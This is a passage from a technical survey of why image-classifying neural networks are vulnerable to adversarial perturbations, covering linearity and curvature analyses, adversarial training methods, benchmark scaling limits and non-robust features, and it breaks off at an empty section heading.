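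The argument is easiest to see for a random linear function. With $d$ inputs, the weight vector $w$ is nearly at right angles to any given image $x$, so the score is typically only about $\lVert w\rVert_2\lVert x\rVert_2/\sqrt d$. The distance to the boundary is the score divided by $\lVert w\rVert_2$, or about $\lVert x\rVert_2/\sqrt d$, which for 784 pixels is 3.6% of the image's length.

Bartlett and colleagues showed that a random ReLU network behaves almost like a linear function near a given input. Individual units switch on and off as the input moves, but the overall gradient hardly changes within a fairly large region around it, so a short step along the gradient is enough to reverse the output. This supports the 2014 linearity argument for networks before training. But the theorem's constants grow with depth, so it is a better guide to how vulnerability changes with the number of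 inputs than to the exact distance needed to reverse a particular network's output.

But if a random network's depth grows fast enough with the number of inputs, its output is almost the same for every image, and small perturbations no longer reverse it. This is the same loss of information that makes very deep plain networks hard to train. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay as close to linear as they were at the start. In the linear regression example, gradient descent leaves the initial weights unchanged in directions that the training data do not use, which suggests one way some of the initial vulnerability could persist.

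### A bias towards non-robust networks

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that training can lead to a vulnerable network even when a robust one fits the same data. They considered networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The theorem makes these assumptions:

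- The inputs have $d$ coordinates and length $\sqrt d$, and different training examples are nearly at right angles to each other.
- Each of the two classes makes up at least a fixed share of the data.
- The number of examples, $m$, is at most $(d+1)/(3(q+1))$, where $q$ is the largest absolute inner product between two different examples.
- The loss is logistic or exponential, and training reaches a point where the network classifies every example correctly.

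A robust network for such data needs only one hidden unit per example. If the examples are exactly at right angles to each other, unit $j$ can compute $\max(0,\,2x_j^\top x/d-1)$, and the output layer multiplies the result by the label $y_j$. Each unit outputs 1 at its own example and 0 at all the others. A perturbation shorter than $\sqrt d/4$ cannot change the network's answer on any training example.

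Gradient flow converges to a different kind of solution. Its direction approaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for the smallest parameters that still give every example a score of at least 1 in the right direction. For the input weights of unit $j$, these conditions require

$$w_j=v_j\sum_{i}\lambda_i\,y_i\,x_i$$

where $v_j$ is the unit's output weight, the numbers $\lambda_i$ are never negative, and the sum covers the examples for which the unit is active. (An example exactly at a unit's switching point may count partially.)

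Subtracting a small multiple of $\sum_k y_kx_k$ from a positive example lowers the weighted sum in units with a positive output weight and raises it in units with a negative one, because the examples are nearly at right angles. Both changes reduce the network's score. Vardi and colleagues proved that a perturbation of this form, with a length of at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/m}$, reverses the classification. Adding the same vector to a negative example reverses its classification too.

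Suppose there are $d = 10{,}000$ inputs and 2,500 training examples exactly at right angles to each other, half from each class. Two hidden units can fit all of them if one unit's weights are the sum of the positive examples divided by $d$ and the other's are the sum of the negative examples divided by $d$. If the two layers share the scale equally, the squares of this network's parameters add up to 1.41, compared with about 5,000 for the robust network with 2,500 units. A bias towards small parameters therefore strongly favours the two-unit network. But a perturbation of length 2 can move any training example to the two-unit network's decision boundary, while the robust network withstands every perturbation shorter than 25.

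The theorem holds for networks of any width and any initial weights. The perturbation depends only on the training data, so it works on every network of this type that gradient flow can reach. Adversarial examples often transfer between real networks in a similar way. In experiments by Vardi and colleagues, the same kind of perturbation also reversed almost all the answers when there were many more training examples than input dimensions, a case the main theorem does not cover.

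A better optimiser would not help here, because even the best solution to the minimum-norm problem satisfies the first-order conditions and is therefore vulnerable. However, the robust alternative outputs zero for any new input that is not close to a stored example, because each of its units responds only near one such example, much like a narrow RBF unit. The theorem shows that a network can fit the training set robustly, but it does not provide one that also classifies new data well.

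The comparison is more relevant to practice if each class consists of several clusters, as a class of animals might contain cats, dogs and horses. A unit that responds to the average of the clusters, which theorists call feature averaging, can recognise all of them, but an attacker can weaken the evidence for every cluster at once. For example, there might be 10,000 inputs and 100 cluster centres of length 100, all at right angles to one another and divided equally between two classes. The boundary of a network with one averaging unit per class is then 10 away from each centre.

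More detailed labels can remove the effect in this example. If the training examples are also labelled by cluster, an averaging unit cannot fit the labels by itself, because it gives the same response to every cluster in its class. A linear model with one score per cluster, trained by gradient descent, places the boundary between any two clusters exactly halfway between their centres. Choosing the class of the highest-scoring cluster then gives a distance of about 71 instead of 10. The optimiser is the same in both cases, but someone has to identify and label the clusters to get the larger distance.

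## Adversarial training and what it does to non-linearity

In the theorem of Vardi and colleagues, gradient methods converge to vulnerable networks partly because the ordinary loss measures errors only at the training examples. Adversarial training measures them at the worst nearby inputs instead. It makes networks more linear near the data, the opposite of what one would expect if networks were vulnerable because they are too linear. Researchers have also made networks more robust simply by penalising curvature. These findings can still be reconciled with the 2014 argument, because a function can be almost flat around each image and bend sharply between classes. Adversarial training is also harder to optimise than ordinary training, and better gradients have brought clear gains.

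### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal of adversarial training as

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The attacker looks for the perturbation that maximises the loss (the inner problem), and the trainer looks for the weights that minimise this maximum (the outer problem). If the trainer gets the maximum close to zero, hardly any permitted perturbation can cause an error, whatever method the attacker uses. But a deep network's loss is neither convex in the weights nor concave in the perturbation, so neither the trainer nor the attacker is guaranteed to find the optimum.

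One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of images and move each to a random point within its budget.
2. Keep the weights fixed and take several PGD steps that raise the loss. Ten steps are common on CIFAR-10.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, using the original labels.
4. Treat the perturbed images as fixed data and move the weights against the gradient of this loss.

The worst perturbations change with the weights, so they must be recomputed at each step. Step 4 treats them as fixed when computing the gradient. This gives the correct gradient of the worst-case loss if the attack has found a unique worst perturbation. If the attack has stopped at a weaker one, the update lowers the loss at that perturbation but may not lower the worst-case loss.

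To test how reliable the inner step is, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The resulting perturbations were far apart and nearly at right angles, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack that relies only on gradients.

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues had used a one-step version that gave equal weight to the loss on each clean image and the loss on the same image perturbed by FGSM. On MNIST with a budget of 0.25, this reduced a maxout network's error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. The error rate on clean digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and averaged 0.78% after they enlarged the layers and changed the rule for when to stop training. The network was still overconfident when the attack succeeded, with a mean confidence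 of 81.4% in its wrong answers.

Another of their results may be a sign of gradient masking. As with thermometer encoding, a transferred attack did better than a direct one, with FGSM examples made against the original network fooling the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time. The difference is small, but FGSM was the only attack they reported here, and the FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues later failed completely under PGD.

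### Lower curvature around the data

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, measured how strongly the loss $\ell$ bends as the image changes. The second derivatives of the loss with respect to pairs of pixel values form the Hessian matrix $H$, whose eigenvalues give the curvature in 3,072 perpendicular directions for a CIFAR-10 image. In a ReLU network, the second derivatives of the scores are zero almost everywhere, even if the function has many kinks nearby. They therefore compared gradients a short distance $h$ apart:

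$$Hz\approx\frac{\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)}{h}$$

They took an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 and trained it on adversarial examples for another 20 passes through the data. Its curvature around test images fell sharply. With a budget of 4/255, the original network had 38.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After the adversarial training, it had 61.0% and 56.9%. A single step now lowered accuracy nearly as much as twenty, as one would expect if the slope hardly changes within the budget.

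A quadratic approximation shows why curvature can matter. Suppose the loss has slope $g$ and curvature $\nu$ in the attacker's direction and has to rise by $c$ before the answer changes. The shortest successful perturbation in that direction is

$$r=\frac{g}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{g^2}}-1\right)$$

With $g=c=1$, this distance is 1 when the curvature is close to zero, 0.5 when it is 4 and 0.33 when it is 12. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds of this form for images with many pixels. The bounds coincide if the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. The average cosine between these two directions rose from 0.43 to 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

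Lower curvature might still have been a side effect of adversarial training and not a cause of the robustness. To test this, they trained networks without adversarial examples and added the penalty

$$\lVert\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\rVert^2$$

where $z$ points along the sign of the gradient. They called the method CURE. A WideResNet-28-10 fine-tuned in this way had 41.4% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, compared with 0.0% after ordinary training and 45.8% after adversarial training. Increasing PGD to 100 steps lowered the figure only to 41.1%, and the gradient-free SPSA attack left 44.5%, so masking is unlikely to explain most of the gain. They concluded that robustness requires less curvature, not more, and called this somewhat surprising in light of the linearity explanation.

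Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured linearity over the whole budget instead of at one distance. Their measure is the largest error that the tangent at the image makes in predicting the loss:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta^\top\nabla\ell(x)\big|$$

They trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of PGD steps in the inner problem. The robust accuracies below come from an attack that targets each wrong class in turn, with a budget of 8/255.

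| PGD steps in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Order of magnitude of $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.42% | 0.0% | 10 |
| 2 | 83.67% | 0.0% | 10 |
| 4 | 87.70% | 45.91% | 0.1 |
| 8 | 87.20% | 46.03% | 0.1 |
| 16 | 86.78% | 46.14% | 0.1 |

The two networks whose loss was most non-linear near the data had no robustness. This is strong evidence that non-linearity by itself does not protect a network.

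Qin and colleagues then built the measure into training. By the definition of $\gamma$, no perturbation within the budget can change the loss by more than $|\delta^\top\nabla\ell(x)|+\gamma(\varepsilon,x)$. Their method, local linearity regularisation (LLR), adds both terms to the ordinary loss. It evaluates the first term at the perturbation where the tangent is least accurate. On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, a ResNet-152 trained with LLR had 47.0% robust accuracy, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training. LLR needed two gradient steps per image instead of 30, which cut training time from 36 hours to 7. At 16/255, neither method kept more than 7% accuracy.

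Qin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests also weaken the 2017 conjecture about PGD. When the attack aimed at each wrong class separately, an adversarially trained network's accuracy fell from 55.3% to 49.8%, although both attacks used only gradients. The LLR network's accuracy fell less, from 55.0% to 52.8%, since a better attack has less to gain when the loss is almost linear. A network trained with CURE kept 45.5% accuracy under the strongest attack, so penalising curvature in a single direction did not quite match adversarial training.

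Low curvature can also help guarantee robustness. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses an upper bound on a network's curvature to derive a distance within which no change to an input can alter the network's prediction. If no layer can enlarge a change in its input, this bound is a sum with one term per layer, so computing it and penalising it during training take little compute.

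### Flat near the data, bent between classes

The apparent contradiction with Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 work comes partly from two uses of the word "linear". They were concerned with scores that keep changing in proportion to the input, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli, Qin and their colleagues measured the linearity of the loss. Cross-entropy is a curved function of the scores, so even a linear classifier has a curved loss. For logistic regression, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian with respect to the input is $p(1-p)\lVert w\rVert_2^2$, where $p$ is the predicted probability, so large weights produce high curvature unless $p$ is close to 0 or 1.

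Suppose a linear model gives an image a score of 2 in favour of the correct class, which corresponds to a loss of 0.127. If an attack can lower the score by 4, the loss rises to 2.127, while the tangent gives only 0.604, so the departure from linearity is 1.52. If the weights are so small that the attack lowers the score by only 0.5, the departure is 0.015. A penalty on $\gamma$ thus discourages a steep linear model as well as a jagged non-linear one. Qin and colleagues proved more generally that, apart from an approximation error, $|\delta^\top\nabla\ell(x)|$ cannot exceed $\sqrt{2\gamma/p_y}$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. A loss that is nearly linear throughout the budget must therefore also be nearly flat, provided the model classifies the image with reasonable confidence.

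A one-dimensional example shows how a robust function can be flat near the data and highly non-linear overall. The training points are at 0, 2 and 4, with correct scores of −1, +1 and −1, and the attacker can move each point by up to 0.8.

- No straight line gets the signs of all three right.
- The wave $-\cos(\pi x/2)$ fits all three points exactly, but moving a point by 0.8 shrinks its score from 1 to 0.31 in size.
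- A function can instead stay at −1 up to 0.8, climb to +1 by 1.2, stay there until 2.8 and return to −1 by 3.2. Its score does not change at all within the budget.

The last function is exactly linear around every training point, with a slope of zero. But it has four kinks and a slope of 5 between the classes, so it is much less like a straight line than the wave is. Measurements of curvature within the budget would not detect these kinks. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that shallow linear models cannot represent this kind of function.

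Real networks may not look quite like this. Mądry and colleagues found that robust classification requires larger networks than ordinary classification, and they took this as a sign that the robust decision boundary is more complicated. However, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw flatter boundaries after adversarial fine-tuning when they plotted two-dimensional slices through the image space. Galloway and colleagues argue that flat boundaries are not ideal, because if a class region has a fixed volume, a sphere maximises the distance from its centre to the nearest boundary, while a flattened region leaves the centre close to the boundary in some directions. The loss can have low curvature near the data whether the boundary further away is flat or curved.

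The flat region also does not necessarily extend beyond the perturbations used in training. Galloway and colleagues note that the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues is vulnerable to several changes, including adding a constant to every pixel, rotating the digit by 20 degrees before the attack, and flipping just five pixels. The CIFAR-10 network gave maximum-confidence classifications to unrecognisable images that started as random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues had hoped that more non-linear models would avoid confident answers of this kind.

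### Collapse in one-step training

The adversarial loss is hard to minimise. For a linear classifier, it depends on $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, whose derivative with respect to a weight jumps from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ as that weight passes through zero. Similar jumps can occur in a deep network when a small change in the weights makes a different perturbation the worst one. The inner attack adds another difficulty because it must find strong perturbations and still be fast enough to run on every batch.

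Training with a one-step attack takes little compute but can suddenly stop working. *ZeroGrad* (2021) describes this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, in which test accuracy under PGD drops drastically within a single pass through the data while training accuracy under FGSM keeps rising. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) tracked this collapse using gradient alignment, the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the image's perturbation budget. In a ResNet-18, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass. The same thing happened in a network with a single convolutional layer, where removing one filter raised alignment from 0.08 back to 0.71.

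In this failure, SGD successfully lowered the training loss, but it did so by masking the gradient, as in the Inception v3 network of Tramèr and colleagues. A stronger optimiser for the weights could lead to the same shortcut just as easily. The weakness is in the inner maximisation, and the remedies address it. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reviews several, including a penalty on poorly aligned gradients, a temporary switch to PGD whenever a collapse begins, and a separate step size for each image.

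### Smooth activations and better gradients

The clearest case of an optimisation problem comes from Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*. They suspected that ReLU's abrupt change of slope at zero gave poor gradients to both the attack and the weight update. To test this without changing the network, they kept ReLU in the forward pass and replaced only its derivative in the backward pass with

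$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10a}}$$

which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the unit's input $a$ increases. De Alfaro had used the same kind of substitution to train his infinity-norm networks. Xie and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a one-step attack and tested it with 200-step PGD at 4/255.

| Where training used the smooth derivative | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
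| Attack only | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Weight update only | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

The third row is the most relevant to the 2014 suggestion. It has the same architecture, attack and objective as the first row and changes only the gradient for the weights. The training loss fell from 2.71 to 2.59, and robust accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points. In ordinary training, the same change raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, so poor gradients seem to be a greater obstacle when the objective includes an attack.

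Lowering the loss by training for longer did not have this benefit. When Xie and colleagues trained the ReLU network for twice as long, the training loss fell to 2.62 and clean accuracy rose by 2.6 points, but robust accuracy fell by 1.8 points. Robustness therefore depends on how an optimiser lowers the loss as well as on how much it lowers it.

Using smooth activations in the forward pass too produced larger gains. The best was SiLU, which multiplies its input by the sigmoid of that input. It raised robust accuracy to 42.3% and clean accuracy to 69.7%. A further experiment isolated the effect of smoothness using the exponential linear unit (ELU), whose slope jumps at zero unless one of its parameters equals 1. Raising this parameter to 2 reduced robust accuracy by 7.9 points, but by only 0.5 points in a version of ELU without the jump.

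The results on CIFAR-10 are less consistent. Some smooth activations improved robustness there by up to 2.3 points, but ELU and SiLU made it worse. Training error was also 10.6 points higher with ELU and 4.1 points higher with SiLU than with ReLU, so optimisation had become harder. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), by contrast, reports that SiLU did best in its CIFAR-10 experiments, but it found no reliable benefit from smoothness in general and still describes ReLU as a good choice. Differences in the training recipe probably explain some of the disagreement.

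Optimising the adversarial loss well can still produce a worse model. In robust overfitting, the adversarial loss keeps falling on the training images but starts to rise on new ones. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that activation functions with low curvature largely mitigate it. Zhang and Li (2023), in *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression*, proved that in some kernel models adversarial training without suitable regularisation can increase both the error on new data and the Lipschitz constant.

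### A quadratic upper bound on the loss

Another way to make up for a weak attack is to minimise a more cautious loss. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, used the fact that cross-entropy is convex in the scores and that its curvature there never exceeds 1/2. If a perturbation changes the vector of scores by $\Delta$, then

$$L(f(x+\delta))\le L(f(x))+\Delta^\top\nabla_fL(f(x))+\tfrac14\lVert\Delta\rVert_2^2$$

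They trained on the right-hand side. For example, a two-class model that gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.105. If the attack lowers the correct score by 1 and raises the other by 1, the true loss rises to 0.60, but the bound is $0.105+0.2+0.5=0.81$. The last term penalises any change in the scores, even if this particular attack did not produce a wrong answer.

In PGD training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the new loss raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.33% to 49.91% but lowered clean accuracy from 81.53% to 80.24%. With N-FGSM, a one-step method that adds strong noise before the attack, it raised robust accuracy from 45.17% to 47.00%. You and Lee also found that the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian was generally smaller with their loss, which agrees with the earlier findings on curvature.

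The bound holds only for the perturbation used in training, so it cannot make up for a bad perturbation. Using the new loss with FGSM-RS, which takes one step from a random start, lowered robust accuracy from 43.34% to 38.48% and clean accuracy by 13 points. You and Lee attribute this to misleading adversarial examples, around which the loss then smooths the network. The loss made almost no difference with two other one-step methods. All of these networks used SGD, so the gains came from a different objective, not a stronger optimiser.

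### Benchmark scores and the limits of scale

On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the best robust accuracy rose from about 46% in 2017 to 73.71% in 2024, and the later figure was measured with the stricter AutoAttack. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) set that record with a very large WideResNet and 500 million training samples, most of them synthetic. The network's clean accuracy was 93.68%, and the previous best robust accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard was 71.07%. On ImageNet, Xie and colleagues reached 58.6% at 4/255 in 2020 with a large network and smooth activations, 11.6 points above the previous best. They used PGD instead of AutoAttack, and the smaller budget makes their result hard to compare with the CIFAR-10 figures.

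Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know how much further scale could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted the adversarial loss to

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow, but $E$ remains. They also let $B$ and $E$ depend on how realistic the synthetic images were. The fitted formula showed that earlier researchers had used models that were too large for their datasets. Following its advice, they trained a network with 79 million parameters that reached 71.59%, about one point more than an earlier network with 267 million parameters and the same training budget.

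Even with perfect synthetic data, the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as the record network needed. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this would take 25,000 modern GPUs 3,000 years. The prediction extrapolates far beyond the data and covers one family of architectures trained in one way, so it does not rule out a better algorithm. The researchers therefore call for more efficient training methods and improved architectures.

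Some of the remaining error may come from the images rather than the network. Three members of the team classified about 64% of the 2,629 adversarial images that had fooled the record network correctly. If people would classify all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had hidden the original object or made it look like something else. Excluding these images, the network's robust accuracy was 79.49%. These figures are rough because there were only three judges, all of them authors, but they suggest that an L-infinity perturbation of up to 8/255 sometimes changes what a small image shows.

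Scale alone has not made networks robust in these experiments. With ordinary training, both the ResNet-18 and the much larger WideResNet of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had 0.0% accuracy under PGD, and larger networks became more robust only when the training objective included an attack or a related penalty. Bartoldson and colleagues also showed the 2,629 images that had fooled their network to GPT-4, a far larger general-purpose model. It classified 44% correctly, 20 percentage points fewer than the human judges. The attack had not targeted GPT-4, and a direct one would probably do more damage. They also cite doubts, from research on large language and vision-language models, about whether defending such models is practical at all, since adversarial training multiplies the already very large amount of computation they need. On CIFAR-10, with ten attack steps per image, each training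 step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

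## Vulnerability that comes from the data

Adversarial training makes networks more robust by changing the objective. Minimising the ordinary objective perfectly would probably still leave them vulnerable. Photographs contain faint patterns that predict the class well but that an attacker can easily reverse, and using them lowers the ordinary loss. Training a robust classifier can also take far more examples than training an accurate one, and fitting noisy labels with a smooth function can take far more parameters than fitting them without that constraint. A competing explanation is that networks are vulnerable because they pack many features into few dimensions.

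### Predictive patterns that an attacker can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels $y=\pm1$, a feature is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]$ is positive, so that it agrees with the label on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker changes every image as harmfully as the budget allows:

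$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

They call a useful feature that fails this second test non-robust.

A small example shows why even a perfect optimiser would rely on such features. Suppose a classifier receives two independent, normally distributed measurements, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The first averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The most accurate classifier uses the sign of $x_1+40x_2$ and is right 98.7% of the time, whereas a classifier using $x_1$ alone is right 84.1% of the time. The combined score averages 5 in one class and −5 in the other, but an attacker who can change each measurement by 0.2 can shift it by $0.2\times41=8.2$, which reduces accuracy to about 8%. Under the same attack, the classifier using $x_1$ alone would still be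 right 79% of the time. The fragile classifier also minimises the expected cross-entropy, so ordinary training would still favour it even with more data or a better optimiser.

Ilyas and colleagues proved a related result for two Gaussian classes. Maximum-likelihood training recovers the true means and covariance, and the remaining vulnerability depends only on the data and the attack. For a fixed total variance, that vulnerability is smallest when the data vary equally in every direction.

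### The relabelling experiment

To find out whether real images contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost nothing else could predict the labels correctly:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that always picks the next class in the list.
3. Use 100 steps of PGD, with an L2 budget of 0.5, to make the network assign the image to the target class.
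4. Label the perturbed image as the target class.
5. Train a new network on these images and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

The new training set looks mislabelled to a person, because a picture that plainly shows a dog might be labelled "frog". The researchers repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a set of animal photographs in nine groups. The table gives accuracy on clean test images.

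| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The result for the fixed rule is lower but more informative. If the rule relabels every dog as a frog, a network that learned to recognise dogs by their shape would call clean dogs frogs. The new network gave the label the rule would assign for only 16.2% of clean test images and the correct label for 43.7%. It must have learned to recognise frogs from the perturbations, so these contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of frogs.

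As a control, Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network. The outcome reversed, and 5.8% of the new network's answers were correct while 65.5% were shifted. PGD could no longer insert patterns that predicted the target class, so the new network learned from the visible objects.

These patterns generalise beyond one training set, although people do not notice them. On CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, the network trained with the fixed rule still classified 44% of images correctly. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) treats the patterns as useful for predicting labels in natural data, even though humans may miss them because our perception is less acute or because they are spread across the whole image.

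Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training image, they altered an unrelated image until an adversarially trained network represented the two in the same way, then gave the altered image the training image's label. A network trained ordinarily on the new images reached 85.4% clean accuracy and 48.2% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.25, compared with 4.5% robust accuracy for one trained ordinarily on the original images. Changing only the data therefore made the ordinarily trained network much more robust. However, the method does not replace adversarial training, because it requires an adversarially trained network, which itself had 82.5% robust accuracy.

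### Objections and replies

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that PGD might also add traces of robust features. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. With random targets, it has no overall correlation with the new labels, but if PGD moves it by 0.1 towards each target, this creates a slight correlation that a network could learn from. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agreed that this can happen with random targets. But with the fixed rule, the robust features point strongly to the wrong label, and PGD's small changes cannot reverse this.

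In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh pointed out that a feature can meet the definition of useful and non-robust merely because it combines a robust, predictive part with a fragile part that predicts nothing. Engstrom and colleagues agreed, but replied that the relabelling experiment would have failed if all non-robust features were like this. The attack would have changed only the fragile part, and the new network would have linked the predictive part to the wrong class.

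Eric Wallace suggested that the new network simply learns the features that the old one had learned. He showed that networks can learn from wrongly labelled images in many settings, and can even learn to classify MNIST digits from pictures of clothing. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this transfer of features is what they had claimed. If the perturbations had exploited only patterns that are useless on natural images, the new network would have learned nothing that worked on the test set.

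The most substantial objection came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He constructed perturbations that fool one network but not ten others trained separately on the same data. At an L-infinity budget of 8/255, they fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time and a newly trained one 0.8% of the time, compared with a 52.1% transfer rate for ordinary PGD examples. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with his perturbations, the new network classified 2.5% of clean images correctly, against 23.7% with PGD. Some adversarial examples are therefore specific to a single network and contain nothing that helps to classify other images.

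Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed otherwise. If all adversarial examples were such bugs, they wrote, robustness might only require better models, which is close to what researchers hoped in 2014. But as long as some adversarial examples exploit predictive patterns, fixing the bugs will not be enough.

Better optimisation does not necessarily remove adversarial vulnerability either. Nakkiran created a dataset of nearly all-black and all-white images (pixel values near −1 or 1), with random noise of up to 0.1 per pixel and wrong labels on 10% of the images. A simple linear classifier can separate black from white under perturbations of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 was robust after one pass through 10,000 training images, but once it reached 99.9% training accuracy, a perturbation of 0.01 could change almost any of its answers.

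Any model that fits this training set perfectly is vulnerable to adversarial examples. Two white images never differ by more than 0.2 in any pixel, and about a tenth of the white training images are labelled "black". A model that reproduces those labels therefore classifies at least one image within 0.2 of every white image as "black". A perfect optimiser would guarantee this vulnerability, but stopping training early avoids it.

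### Robust learning can need more examples

Non-robust features make the most accurate classifier fragile even with unlimited data. With limited data, a model can be fragile although the most accurate classifier is robust. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes of points in $d$ dimensions,

$$x=y\,\theta+\sigma z$$

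where $y=\pm1$ is the class, $\theta$ is an unknown vector of length $\sqrt d$, and $z$ is standard normal noise. If $\sigma$ is at most a small constant times $d^{1/4}$, a single example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weight vector $w$.

Suppose $d=10{,}000$, every coordinate of $\theta$ is 1 or −1, and $\sigma=5$. The score $y\,w^\top x$ of a new point averages about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is almost always right. But $w$ is mostly noise, and the absolute values of its weights add up to about 40,700. An attacker who can change each coordinate by 0.5 lowers the score by about 20,300 and almost always succeeds. Averaging ten examples leaves much less noise in the weights, so the same attack lowers the score by only about 7,500, and robust accuracy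 rises to about 99%.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that when $\sigma$ grows in proportion to $d^{1/4}$, robust learning takes on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor. With fewer, every learning algorithm, linear or not, has a robust error close to one half. The argument for this limit is short:

1. Suppose the coordinates of $\theta$ are themselves random, with mean 0 and variance 1. After $n$ examples, the learner's best estimate of $\theta$ is a vector $m$ whose coordinates have a typical size of $\sqrt n/\sigma$.
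2. The attacker subtracts $y\,m$ from each new point, which removes everything that the examples had revealed about its class. The learner can then only guess.
3. This attack stays within the budget if the largest coordinate of $m$, roughly $\sqrt{2n\log d}/\sigma$, is below $\varepsilon$. For $\sigma=c\,d^{1/4}$, that holds as long as $n$ is below about $c^2\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/(2\log d)$.

Unlimited computing power would not help here, unlike in the computationally hard tasks of Bubeck and colleagues, because the training data contain too little information. This limit also applies to adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a wide ResNet that fitted the training images almost perfectly under attack but reached only 47% accuracy on attacked test images, so SGD had solved the training problem but the robustness did not generalise.

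Non-linearity helps in the second model, unlike in the Gaussian model. In the second model, every coordinate is 1 or −1, and each class has a typical pattern from which individual coordinates deviate at random. A linear classifier again needs a number of examples that grows roughly with $\sqrt d$ to become robust. If the model first rounds each coordinate to 1 or −1, which removes small perturbations as it would on black-and-white digits, one example is enough. On MNIST, adding such a thresholding layer gave almost state-of-the-art robustness at $\varepsilon=0.1$.

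The additional examples may not need labels. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split the robust error into wrong answers on clean inputs and answers that change under attack. The second part can be measured without labels, and training on unlabelled images to reduce it improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved for similar Gaussian and binary models of the data that additional examples can at first widen the difference between robust and ordinary models' errors on clean test data.

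### The parameters needed for a smooth fit

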